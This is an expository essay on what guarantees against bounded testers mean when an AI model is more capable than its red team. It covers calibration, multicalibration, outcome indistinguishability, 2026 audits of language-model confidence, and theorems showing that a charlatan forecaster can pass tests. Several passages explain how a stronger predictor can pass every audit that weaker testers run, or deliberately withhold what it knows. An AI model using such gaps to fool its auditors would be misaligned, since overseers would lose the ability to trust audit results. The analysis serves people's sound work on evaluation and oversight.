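# What guarantees against efficient adversaries mean when the red team is weaker than the AI model

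## What it means to guarantee something against a class of testers

Much of the testing that developers do before releasing an AI model is a search for faults. A red team is a group of people, often helped by other models, that looks for inputs on which a model behaves badly. The name comes from American military war games, which set "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity specialists later used it for people who try to break into a computer system on its owner's behalf. In AI, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, testers typically learn what a model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, until it does it.

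The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. In the mathematics of prediction, an auditor is just a function that picks out cases where predictions may be wrong. In both uses, an auditor is a person or program that looks for faults.

When a red team or auditor finds nothing, it is hard to know how reassuring that is. Theoretical computer scientists make one kind of reassurance precise by specifying a class of testers, usually every procedure that runs within some limit on computation, and proving that no tester in the class can find a fault. The proof does not cover testers outside the class.

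### Calibration

The simplest object to test is a predictor, a function that assigns a probability to each case, such as the probability that it rains tomorrow or that a patient survives for five years. We can observe whether it rains but not the probability of rain, so we can't directly check a forecast of 60%. Forecasters have long settled for calibration, which means that among the cases to which the predictor assigns probability v, a fraction v turn out positive. In the example given in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), it rains on 60% of the days when the forecast is 60%.

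Calibration is useful to anyone who has to act on a forecast. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. The best rule given the true probabilities is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

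Gopalan and Hu also describe calibration as a test that compares two kinds of pairs. One kind pairs each prediction with the real outcome, and the other pairs it with the toss of a coin weighted by the prediction. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the two kinds of pairs have identical distributions. In that case, a tester that sees only these pairs cannot tell which kind it is seeing, however much computing power it has.

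### The general form

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned this comparison into a definition with a dial on it. There are two sources. One supplies a case together with its real outcome; the other supplies a case together with an outcome drawn according to the predictor's probability. A distinguisher is a procedure A that receives a sample from one of the two and answers "yes" or "no". Its advantage is the gap between how often it answers "yes" on each:

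advantage of A = | Pr[A answers "yes" on a real sample] − Pr[A answers "yes" on a modelled sample] |

A distinguisher that answers "yes" on 70% of real samples and 65% of modelled ones has an advantage of 0.05. One with advantage zero learns nothing. The guarantee is then a single line:

for every A in C, the advantage of A is at most ε

Here C is the class of testers and ε is a small number. Cryptographers had used this form of guarantee for decades before anyone applied it to forecasts. They used it, for instance, to compare the output of a cipher with random bits. Multicalibration is closely related. It requires calibration on every subgroup that an auditor in a given class can pick out.

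C is usually a set of efficient procedures, and the two common measures of efficiency are polynomial time and circuit size. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. On an input of 100 bits, a procedure that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that tries all 2ⁿ strings needs about 10³⁰. Circuit size is the number of elementary logic gates, each turning two bits into one, needed to build the procedure for inputs of one fixed length. Circuit size gives a concrete figure for what a particular tester can do this year, whereas polynomial time describes only how the number of steps grows with n.

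### Three bits and a coin

Suppose each case consists of three bits, each set by a fair coin toss. The outcome is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A predictor that always outputs 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all cases have outcome 1.

Suppose an auditor can read only the first two bits and the outcome. In the real source, the third bit is a fair coin, and flipping it flips the parity. The outcome is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first two bits are, and each of the eight combinations of two bits and an outcome has probability 1/8. In the modelled source, the outcome is a fair coin by construction, so each combination again has probability 1/8. Because the two distributions are the same, any rule the auditor adopts will produce "yes" equally often on both, and the advantage is 0 however much computing power the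 auditor has.

Suppose the auditor also reads the third bit and answers "yes" whenever the outcome equals the parity of all three. It then answers "yes" every time on real samples and half the time on modelled ones, which gives an advantage of 1/2. No rule does better, because the real source spreads its probability evenly over 8 of the 16 possible combinations and the modelled source over all 16, so the largest possible advantage is 8 × (1/8 − 1/16) = 1/2.

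Nothing about the predictor changed between the two audits, only the class of testers.

Limiting testers by circuit size gives the same result and is closer to the theory. A sample contains four values, the three bits and the outcome, and any three of them behave as independent fair coins in both sources. A circuit with two gates can take in at most three values, so its advantage is 0. A circuit with three gates can take in all four, and its advantage can be 1/2. With n bits instead of three, every circuit of n − 1 gates has advantage 0 and some circuit of n gates has advantage 1/2. A guarantee can therefore hold perfectly against circuits of one size and fail against circuits with one more gate.

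The two-bit auditor fails because it lacks information, but an auditor with the whole record can also fail because it lacks computing power. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is fixed at 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, in a pattern that no efficient observer can detect. A predictor that gives everyone 1/2 then passes every efficient test, although it is off by 1/2 for each individual. They acknowledge that their methods can produce an incorrect model whose faults efficient inspection will not detect.

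### Who tests, what they see, what counts

The one-line guarantee does not specify who is in C, what A may see, or what counts as success. Anyone offered such a guarantee should ask for these details.

In a theorem, the class C might be all circuits of up to a million gates, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a real red team is a particular set of people with a deadline. CSET points out that the developer's guesses about likely harms shape who is on the team and which scenarios they try, so the team can inherit the developer's blind spots. There is also no accepted way to convert six weeks of work by thirty specialists into a number of gates. When a company reports that its red team found nothing, C is strictly the list of things the team did.

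The guarantee depends on what A may see as much as on how much A can compute. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of survival. The board might get only patients' files and outcomes, or it might also get the program's prediction for each of those patients, permission to query the program about any patient, or the code itself. Each step allows stronger tests. More samples can also help. If the three-bit auditor gets ten samples from the same source and answers "yes" only when all ten outcomes match the parity, the modelled source passes with probability 1/1024, and the advantage rises from 1/2 to more than 0.999. The two-bit auditor's advantage stays at zero however many samples it gets.

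Proposals for auditing AI companies also grade audit results by how much access the auditor has. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, and can rule out material deception by the company at the highest. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

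A distinguisher succeeds when its advantage exceeds ε, but whether a red team has succeeded is a matter of judgment. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If 200 requests yield 10 complete answers and 30 partial ones, the rate is 5% or 20%, depending on whether partial answers count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) addresses the more basic question of when such rates measure a system's safety at all.

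### Guarantees and track records

"Nobody can find a fault in this" may be any of three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A guarantee is unconditional when C contains every procedure. If the predictor in the parity example output the parity itself, the real and modelled sources would be identical, and no tester could tell them apart, however powerful. An unconditional guarantee still depends on what the testers can see. Perfect calibration is unconditional for testers who see only predictions and outcomes. The predictor that always outputs 1/2 meets this guarantee, but an auditor with three bits can fault it immediately.

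A class-relative guarantee covers the testers in C. Its proof often assumes that some problem is hard. A cryptographic reduction, for example, turns any successful attack on a system into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. If the assumption is true, the guarantee also covers future testers in C.

A track record is the claim that no tester so far has succeeded. It covers only the attempts people have made, and a new tester of ordinary ability may still succeed. Most of what anyone can say about an AI model's safety after red-teaming is of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but that red teams sometimes miss them. CSET says more bluntly that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and that people often treat the result as a guarantee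 anyway.

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that its researchers had found with a model, Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other was on versions of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Experts had missed both attacks in years of review, Constantin reported in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026). The model took 60 hours to halve HAWK's key strength, and each discovery cost about $100,000. Neither attack affected a system in use.

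On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses, and said the flaws "have always existed" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). If so, the flaws were present throughout the years when no one had reported them.

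### Predictions and hostile inputs

So far, the testers have mostly been unable to choose their cases. A guarantee about predictions is an average over naturally occurring cases, so it can hold even if the predictor makes rare, disastrous errors. If a predictor is badly wrong on one case in a million and right on the rest, those errors add at most a millionth to the advantage of a tester with one sample.

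Because a red team chooses its inputs, the matching guarantee would be that, for every tester A in C, the probability that A produces an input on which the model misbehaves is at most ε. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues call robustness, which includes withstanding deliberate attempts to make a system act harmfully. Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly one string of 100 bits. A tester who tries strings at random will in practice never find it, while a tester who already has it will succeed on the first attempt.

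That second tester is a problem for the theory, because a procedure that only prints one 100-bit string is tiny and so belongs to any class that contains all small circuits. For a fixed model, a guarantee against all small circuits is therefore roughly a claim that no short bad input exists, which is usually far more than anyone can prove. Cryptographers avoid this by fixing the attacker before drawing a secret key at random, so that no attacker can have the answer built in. With an AI model the order is reversed, because the developer trains the model before the red team attacks it. The red team is limited by the work of finding the string, which circuit size does not measure.

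### A model outside the class

All these definitions place limits only on the tester. The thing under test is just a function, and what else it could do plays no part in the definitions. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, but less obviously so for an AI model with a higher measured general ability than the people and programs that test it, a difference known as a capability gap.

Suppose the auditor with two bits faces a source that outputs 1/2 every time. The source may also lack access to the third bit, in which case 1/2 is the best it can do. Or it may have all three bits, have computed the parity, and output 1/2 anyway. The same theorem shows that the auditor's advantage is zero in both cases. This leaves open what the auditor may conclude about a model outside the class its testers belong to.

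## Calibration that no auditor in a class can fault

A large enough predictor can pass every test that weaker auditors could run on its forecasts and still give probabilities far from the true ones. Multicalibration makes this idea precise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness, so that a risk score would mean the same thing for many groups of people at once.

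### The definition

Let x be a case, y its outcome (1 or 0) and f(x) the probability of outcome 1 that the predictor assigns. An auditor function c takes a case together with its prediction and returns a weight between −1 and 1. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, define f as multicalibrated for a class C of such functions, with error γ, if

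|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ for every c in C

where E is the average over cases from one fixed distribution. Where predictions are too low, y − f(x) is positive on average, and where they are too high it is negative. The auditor's task is to choose weights that make these errors add up instead of cancelling out.

The simplest weights are 1 inside some group and 0 outside it. The average is then the group's share of the population times the average error within the group. Suppose patients over 70 make up 20% of all patients, the predictor gives them a 50% chance of survival on average, and 40% survive. The average is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.02, which breaks a guarantee with γ = 0.01 but not one with γ = 0.05. Small groups get little protection, because the average for a group that makes up 1% of the population can't exceed 0.01 in size even if every prediction is completely wrong.

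Because c also takes the prediction as an input, an auditor can single out the patients over 70 who received a prediction of exactly 50%. This matters in an example from Dwork and colleagues, where every outcome in a population is a fair coin toss and a predictor assigns 0 or 1 to each person in a fixed, random-looking pattern. On any simple group, its average prediction is about 1/2, which is correct. An auditor that picks out the people with prediction 1 finds that only half of them have outcome 1, and the average is 1/2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1/4.

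### Auditors and distinguishers

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are nearly the same requirement when testers see a case, its outcome and its prediction, even though one concerns errors on groups and the other concerns telling two sources apart.

Take a distinguisher A and write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For each case, compare its answers under the two possible outcomes:

c(x, f(x)) = A(x, 1, f(x)) − A(x, 0, f(x))

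The real and modelled sources contain the same cases with the same predictions, and only the outcomes differ. If A gives the same answer under both outcomes, that case adds nothing to A's advantage. If the answers differ, the case adds the gap between the true probability and f(x), with a plus or minus sign. Averaging over all cases gives

advantage of A = |E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]|

which is exactly the quantity in the definition of multicalibration. To go the other way, start with a group and let A answer "yes" when the case belongs to the group and the outcome is 1. The advantage of this A equals the group's share times its average error.

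This works only if the class of auditor functions includes the c computed from each distinguisher A. Computing c takes two runs of A and a subtraction, so a guarantee against auditor functions of slightly more than 2s gates covers all distinguishers of s gates.

Dwork and colleagues prove the equivalence for a stricter version of multicalibration, which limits the average error inside each group without multiplying it by the group's share of the population. This version requires a tighter bound on the distinguishers' advantage. Suppose predictions take ten values and every group contains at least 10% of the population. To keep the errors below 0.1 in this stricter sense, their theorem requires that no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.1² × 0.1/10 = 0.0001.

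We can also measure how much error an audit misses. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) explain in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that if the class contains every possible distinguisher, the largest advantage equals the average distance between f(x) and the true probability. For the constant prediction of 1/2 in the three-bit parity example, both equal 1/2. The auditors with two bits have an advantage of 0, so they can't detect any of the predictor's error.

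### Repairing a fault

An auditor who finds a violation has also found a way to improve the predictor. Suppose that for some c the average E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))] equals β. Replace f with f + βc, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. Write L for the squared loss, the average of (y − f(x))². Then

L(f + βc) = L(f) − 2β · E[c · (y − f)] + β² · E[c²]

The middle term is −2β², by the definition of β. The last term is at most β², because c lies between −1 and 1. The loss therefore falls by at least β². Clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the loss, since every outcome is 0 or 1.

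In the parity example, f is 1/2 everywhere and the loss is 1/4. Let c be 1 when the parity of the three bits is 1 and −1 when it is 0. The error y − f(x) is then 1/2 in the first case and −1/2 in the second, so c · (y − f) is always 1/2 and β = 1/2. The repaired predictor outputs 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when the parity is 1 and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 when it is 0. It is always right, so the loss falls from 1/4 to 0, a drop of exactly β².

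A less effective auditor reduces the loss more slowly. If c is 1 when the parity is 1 and 0 otherwise, β is only 1/4. The repair raises the prediction to 3/4 for half of the cases and leaves the rest at 1/2, so the loss falls from 8/32 to 5/32. For an auditor with two bits, β is 0 for every choice of c, so there is nothing to repair.

### How large the predictor must be

We repeat the repair until no auditor in the class detects a violation larger than ε. The process must stop because each repair lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount, and the loss has a lower bound.

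A predictor that always outputs 1/2 has an average squared distance of at most 1/4 from the true probabilities. Each repair reduces that distance by more than ε², which is 0.0025 when ε = 0.05, so there can be at most 100 repairs. Suppose the testers are circuits with a million gates. Each repair adds two copies of one tester and some arithmetic, at most about 3 million gates in total, so the finished predictor has at most about 300 million. Dwork and colleagues state the general bound as O(s/ε²) gates for testers of size s, where O omits a constant factor. Halving ε quadruples the bound.

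The bound doesn't depend on how the outcomes are generated. Even if generating them took 10³⁰ gates, a predictor with 300 million gates could satisfy every tester with a million. The predictor doesn't have to learn the true pattern, because it only has to remove the errors that testers of this size can detect.

In this construction the predictor may be 300 times larger than any of its testers, which puts it well outside their class. The construction applies only to testers who see samples. Testers who may query the predictor about cases they choose can be far harder to satisfy.

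It is also much easier to prove that such a predictor exists than to construct one. Each round of the construction requires finding a violation, and the simplest method that Dwork and colleagues describe is to try every tester in the class, which is infeasible when the testers are million-gate circuits. The data requirement is milder. In the basic setting, where testers don't see the predictions, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of testers and with 1/ε⁴, according to Hu and colleagues.

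### Ordinary training

Developers usually train a model by choosing a network and adjusting it to reduce its loss, without running through a list of auditors. Błasiok and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, this training alone nearly always produces multicalibration.

Their theorem concerns networks of n nodes, the units that make up a neural network, and auditors that are networks of k nodes. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, any n-node network whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated against all k-node auditors, with error at most √(α + ε).

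The proof uses the repair step. Suppose the best network with n nodes has a violation of size β that a k-node auditor can find. Combining the network with the auditor and two extra nodes produces a repaired predictor with n + k + 2 nodes and a loss lower by at least β². A violation larger than √α is therefore possible only if k + 2 additional nodes can reduce the best achievable loss by more than α. The best achievable loss starts at 1 or less, never rises as networks grow, and can't go below 0, so among sizes spaced k + 2 apart, at most 1/α can be followed by a drop that large. There are k + 2 such series of sizes, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes in total can have a violation larger than √α.

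With k = 1000 and α = 0.01, there are at most 1002/0.01 = 100,200 exceptional sizes. At any other size, the best network has no violation above 0.1 that a thousand-node auditor could find. If training gets only within 0.01 of the best loss, the limit rises to √0.02, about 0.14. A developer who picked a size at random from one to a billion nodes would pick an exceptional one at most about once in 10,000 tries.

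An error of 0.1 is a loose standard, though. It allows an average error of 0.2 on a group containing half the population and any error on a group containing a tenth of it. Tightening it to 0.01 means setting α to 0.0001, which raises the limit on exceptional sizes to about 10 million, or 1% of the sizes up to a billion.

Błasiok and colleagues couldn't show that networks really have this many exceptional sizes. For a simpler family, functions that read only a limited number of input bits, they constructed a case with at least k/(6π²α) of them, which is about 1,700 for the same numbers. They also showed that a developer can avoid the exceptions by minimising the loss plus a penalty of α/(k + 2) per node. The result is always multicalibrated, and a network of 100,200 nodes or fewer is enough.

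The theorem is about what networks can represent. It assumes that the developer has unlimited data and computing power and reaches nearly the lowest loss possible, but it does not show that any actual training method does so. The paper warns specifically against concluding that optimisation by itself produces fairness. The result also does not hold for every kind of model. In logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs, the predictor with the lowest loss may fail even ordinary calibration.

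Still, the theorem means that passing an audit can be weak evidence that a predictor's probabilities are close to the truth. A well-trained predictor that is much larger than its auditors should pass, and the two-bit auditor passes both the constant 1/2 and the parity itself. Suppose strong predictors pass an audit 99% of the time when their probabilities are close to the truth and 98% of the time when they aren't. A pass then multiplies the odds that the probabilities are close to the truth by 99/98, which is hardly enough to justify paying for the audit.

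A failed audit is much more informative than a passed one, because it means that a small addition to the model would have reduced its loss and training didn't find it. So an audit by weaker testers is a reasonable check on how well the developer trained the predictor, but a poor check on whether its probabilities are the true ones.

### Who can rely on a pass

One can object that the true probabilities don't matter. People use forecasts to make decisions, and someone whose decisions are simple enough may not need a better forecast than one that no auditor in the class can fault.

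In the umbrella example, carrying it needlessly has a loss of 0.1 and getting wet has a loss of 0.9. Suppose you decide whether to carry it using any rule based on the forecast and perhaps some other facts. For each day, let c be the loss if it rains minus the loss if it stays dry, so c is −0.1 when you carry the umbrella and 0.9 when you don't. The rule's actual average loss differs from the loss that the forecasts imply by exactly E[c · (y − f)]. If this c belongs to the class C, the difference is at most γ.

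Suppose one person trusts the forecast and carries an umbrella whenever it is 10% or higher, while another follows a rule of her own. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, the first person could not do worse on average than the second. Each person's loss may differ from the value the forecasts imply by up to γ, so the first person can do worse by at most 2γ, or 0.02 per day when γ = 0.01. This bound holds for any rule the second person follows, as long as the c for each person's rule is in the class.

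The same argument works for a farmer or an airline with different losses, and the predictor doesn't need retraining. Theorists call such a predictor an omnipredictor. The general theorem covers every convex loss function that changes at a limited rate, and compares the predictor with a benchmark set of models built from C. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the theorem to earlier work by Gopalan and others.

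The guarantee therefore gives decision-makers inside the class almost everything they could want. Hu and colleagues argue that a well-chosen class can even be a better standard than overall accuracy. Their example is a system that tells a self-driving car whether the road is blocked. Mistaking leaves for an obstacle matters much less than missing a parked vehicle. If small circuits are enough to recognise the serious obstructions, a guarantee against small circuits targets the errors that matter. A predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 may be preferable to one with 0.1 for both.

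Someone outside the class may still be able to exploit the same predictions. Suppose a bookmaker uses the predictor that always outputs 1/2 and offers even odds on the parity of the three bits. Customers who know two of the bits break even on average, whatever strategy they use. A customer who knows all three wins every bet, so the bookmaker goes bankrupt even though the guarantee against two-bit auditors still holds.

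Dwork and colleagues describe the constant prediction of 1/2 as the best computationally feasible understanding of outcomes whose pattern no efficient observer can detect. That seems right for a doctor and a patient who are both efficient observers. It is less reassuring when an attacker or the AI model itself is more capable than the class of efficient observers.

The argument about the self-driving car also depends on serious errors being easier to recognise than trivial ones. In security, serious errors are often harder to recognise. Experts overlooked the weakness in HAWK for years, while a spelling mistake in a cryptographic standard is easy to find. In such cases, a class of small testers would protect better against trivial errors than serious ones.

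### Language models in 2026

The discussion so far concerns predictors that would pass the audit. To test whether current language models do, researchers usually ask a model for an answer and the probability that it is right. The stated probability serves as f(x), and y is 1 if the answer is correct. The squared loss of these predictions is also called the Brier score.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer,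 with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The comparison with humans is weak because there was only one volunteer. But calibration varied widely between models and didn't simply follow accuracy. Larger models in the same family and generation were better calibrated, though newer models were not always better than older ones.

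The calibration errors in other studies are often plain enough for the simplest auditor to detect. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tests how models answer questions from documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90% or more. On clean documents, 123 answers met that threshold. Their average confidence was 98.5%, and 82.9% were right. An auditor function that equals 1 on these answers has β = 0.829 − 0.985 = −0.156. Lowering the confidence of each of these answers by 0.156 would reduce their squared loss by about 0.024. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean documents and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

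*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which adds images. All eight models tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with stated confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy. The largest gap was 59.6 points.

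The most extreme test used open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They removed 13 that had already been solved or were faulty as written. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the other 87, but it settled 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

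Settling nine conjectures is impressive in itself, and the forecasts were somewhat informative, since a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. The constant auditor has β = 0.103 − 0.617 = −0.514 here. A single repair would reduce the loss from 0.351 to about 0.087, but calculating the repair requires knowing the results.

The overconfidence violates multicalibration even though the model picked the conjectures itself, at least if it picked them by their stated probability, because a very small auditor can pick out the group "every case with a prediction of at least 50%."

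These results don't contradict the theorem about training, which applies to a network whose developer has minimised the loss on the outcome in question. A stated confidence, by contrast, is text that a model produces after training aimed at many other things. But the results do show that a large, capable model won't automatically pass weak auditors. In 2026, even crude audits of stated confidence find faults worth fixing.

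Errors are harder to see once the overall average is right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an auditor that finds its own groups. It learns to place cases with similar errors close together, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. A penalty stops it from shrinking neighbourhoods to single cases. They first tested it on 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters, with a predictor that was overconfident in one, underconfident in another and well calibrated in the third. The overall calibration looked nearly perfect, but the auditor recovered the pattern of errors with a correlation of 0.95. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, it found hidden regions of miscalibration in many model-benchmark combinations, but not all.

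Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show what happens when the auditor has more information. They predicted whether answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, were correct, and corrected the predictions topic by topic with a version of the repair procedure. For computer security answers with a predicted accuracy of 70–80%, the predictions looked well calibrated, averaging 76.1% against an actual accuracy of 74.7%.

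Then they divided the same answers according to the model's written reasoning. Where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, although the average prediction was 75.6%. Among the rest, 90.6% were correct, and the average prediction was 76.4%. These errors had cancelled out, so auditors checking by topic could hardly fault the predictor, but the errors were large and obvious to anyone who also read the reasoning. Adding groups based on the reasoning to the repair procedure lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on the four benchmarks.

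All of these audits depend on knowing which answers are correct. When people can establish that, they need few labels. Choi and colleagues simulated an audit of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro in which humans check 200 answers, chosen at random from each confidence level in proportion to how common that level is. The estimated accuracy was typically within about 2.5 percentage points of the true 80.5%. This method works however capable or badly calibrated the model is, provided that the humans judge the answers correctly.

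Replacing the people with another model proved much harder. A judge model makes mistakes, so an auditor needs human labels to measure its error rates and correct for them. Of 56 pairings of a judge with a model to be judged, only six saved any human labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time. The audit with Sonnet 5 would have needed four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. The more often a model is right, the less a judge's overall accuracy shows about whether it can spot the remaining errors.

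## Testing whether a forecaster knows anything

The predictors discussed so far had nothing to gain from passing the audit. A forecaster who has a reputation to protect and knows exactly how a test works may choose forecasts to pass it. Theorists usually study this with a weather forecaster who announces tomorrow's chance of rain each evening. After n days, a tester compares the n forecasts with the n outcomes and passes or fails the forecaster. The forecaster may be an expert who knows the real probabilities or a charlatan who knows nothing about the weather, and the tester wants to pass experts and fail charlatans.

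### Two properties of a test

Theorists call whatever produces the outcomes Nature. A Nature assigns a chance of rain to each day, given the weather up to then. A test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε if

for every Nature: Pr[a forecaster who announces the real probabilities passes] ≥ 1 − ε

A charlatan can ignorantly pass a test with probability 1 − ε if there is a forecasting rule, which may toss coins, such that

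for every sequence of n outcomes: Pr[the rule passes] ≥ 1 − ε

The second probability concerns only the rule's own coin tosses. The rule may use past outcomes, but it needs no knowledge of the weather because it works on every sequence.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example in which the tester only compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. Its rule for passing amounts to forecasting a 50% chance of rain on the first day and then predicting yesterday's weather with certainty. The first forecast adds 1/2 to the total of the forecasts, and each rainy day before the final day adds 1, so the total always differs from the number of rainy days by exactly 1/2. After 100 days, the average forecast and the share of rainy days differ by 0.005, whatever the weather.

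Calibration is harder to fake, because it compares forecasts with outcomes separately at each forecast level. Any forecaster who doesn't randomise will fail on some sequence. For example, if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, it always rains after a low forecast and never after a high one. Randomising avoids this failure, because a sequence fixed in advance can't be chosen to contradict forecasts that depend on later coin tosses. In 1998, Foster and Vohra constructed a randomised rule that is calibrated with high probability on every such sequence.

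### Sandroni's theorem

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proved that no test with a fixed deadline can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from a charlatan who doesn't. If the informed forecaster passes a test with probability 1 − ε, the charlatan can also pass it with probability 1 − ε.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes, possibly at random, and the forecaster chooses a forecasting rule. The forecaster's payoff is the probability of passing. If Nature had to reveal its random strategy first, the forecaster could work out and announce the real chance of rain for each day. The forecaster would then pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test passes true forecasts with at least that probability. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in games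 of this kind can guarantee as much when committing first as when committing second. So the forecaster has a randomised rule that passes with probability at least 1 − ε without knowing anything about Nature's strategy.

With ε = 0.05, the charlatan passes at least 95% of the time and an expert passes at most 100% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the forecaster is an expert by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

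The requirement to pass every expert puts the tester at a large disadvantage. Dwork and colleagues point out that the charlatan only has to do as well as an expert would under whichever hypothetical Nature makes experts most likely to fail, rather than as well as an expert would on the actual weather.

Other tests can be even worse, because they pass a charlatan and fail an expert. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example in which the tester picks a benchmark distribution and passes the forecaster if the observed sequence was more likely under the forecasts than under the benchmark. If the benchmark is a fair coin flip for each of ten days, each of the 1024 possible sequences has probability 1/1024. The charlatan picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others probability 1/1023. He fails only if the sequence he picked occurs, so he passes with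 probability 1023/1024. If the weather really is a fair coin flip each day, an expert who says so always fails, because she gives the observed sequence the same probability as the benchmark does.

Sandroni's proof shows that a rule exists, but it sets no limit on the computation needed to find or run it. Over 100 days, Nature can choose among about 10³⁰ sequences. If charlatans have only ordinary computers, the theorem may not help them.

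### Forecasters with limited computing power

*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) starts with a tester who has somewhat more computing power than the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster, F, uses no randomness and its program runs in t(n) steps. The tester builds a weather sequence that F predicts badly, one day at a time. She runs F on the weather so far, then makes the next day dry if F gives rain a chance of 50% or more, and rainy otherwise. F therefore gives each day's outcome a probability of at most 1/2, and the whole n-day sequence a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ.

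The test passes every forecaster unless the bad sequence occurs. If it does, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each day's outcome, and fails the forecaster if the product is below ε. An expert can fail only if an event with a real probability below ε happens, so the test passes the truth. But if Nature always produces the bad sequence, F is certain to fail once 1/2ⁿ is below ε, which takes seven days for ε = 0.01. An expert would have predicted the sequence with certainty and passed.

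Running this test takes t(n) times some polynomial in n steps, because the tester has to simulate F. Fortnow and Vohra extended the construction to all forecasters with running time t(n) at once. They list the forecasters and build a single sequence that goes against forecaster 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on. The sequence goes against each forecaster on enough days to make it fail eventually, though one far down the list may pass for a long time.

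As Fortnow and Vohra say, this result is not very surprising. Their next test is much more surprising, because the tester can be far weaker than the forecaster. She reads the outcomes as binary numbers, first a number m and then its supposed prime factors, and proceeds as follows.

1. If the list is not the correct factorisation of m, the forecaster passes.
2. If it is correct, she multiplies together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each bit after m. The product is the probability that the forecaster, having seen m, gave to the correct factors.
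3. The forecaster passes if this product is at least ε, and fails otherwise.

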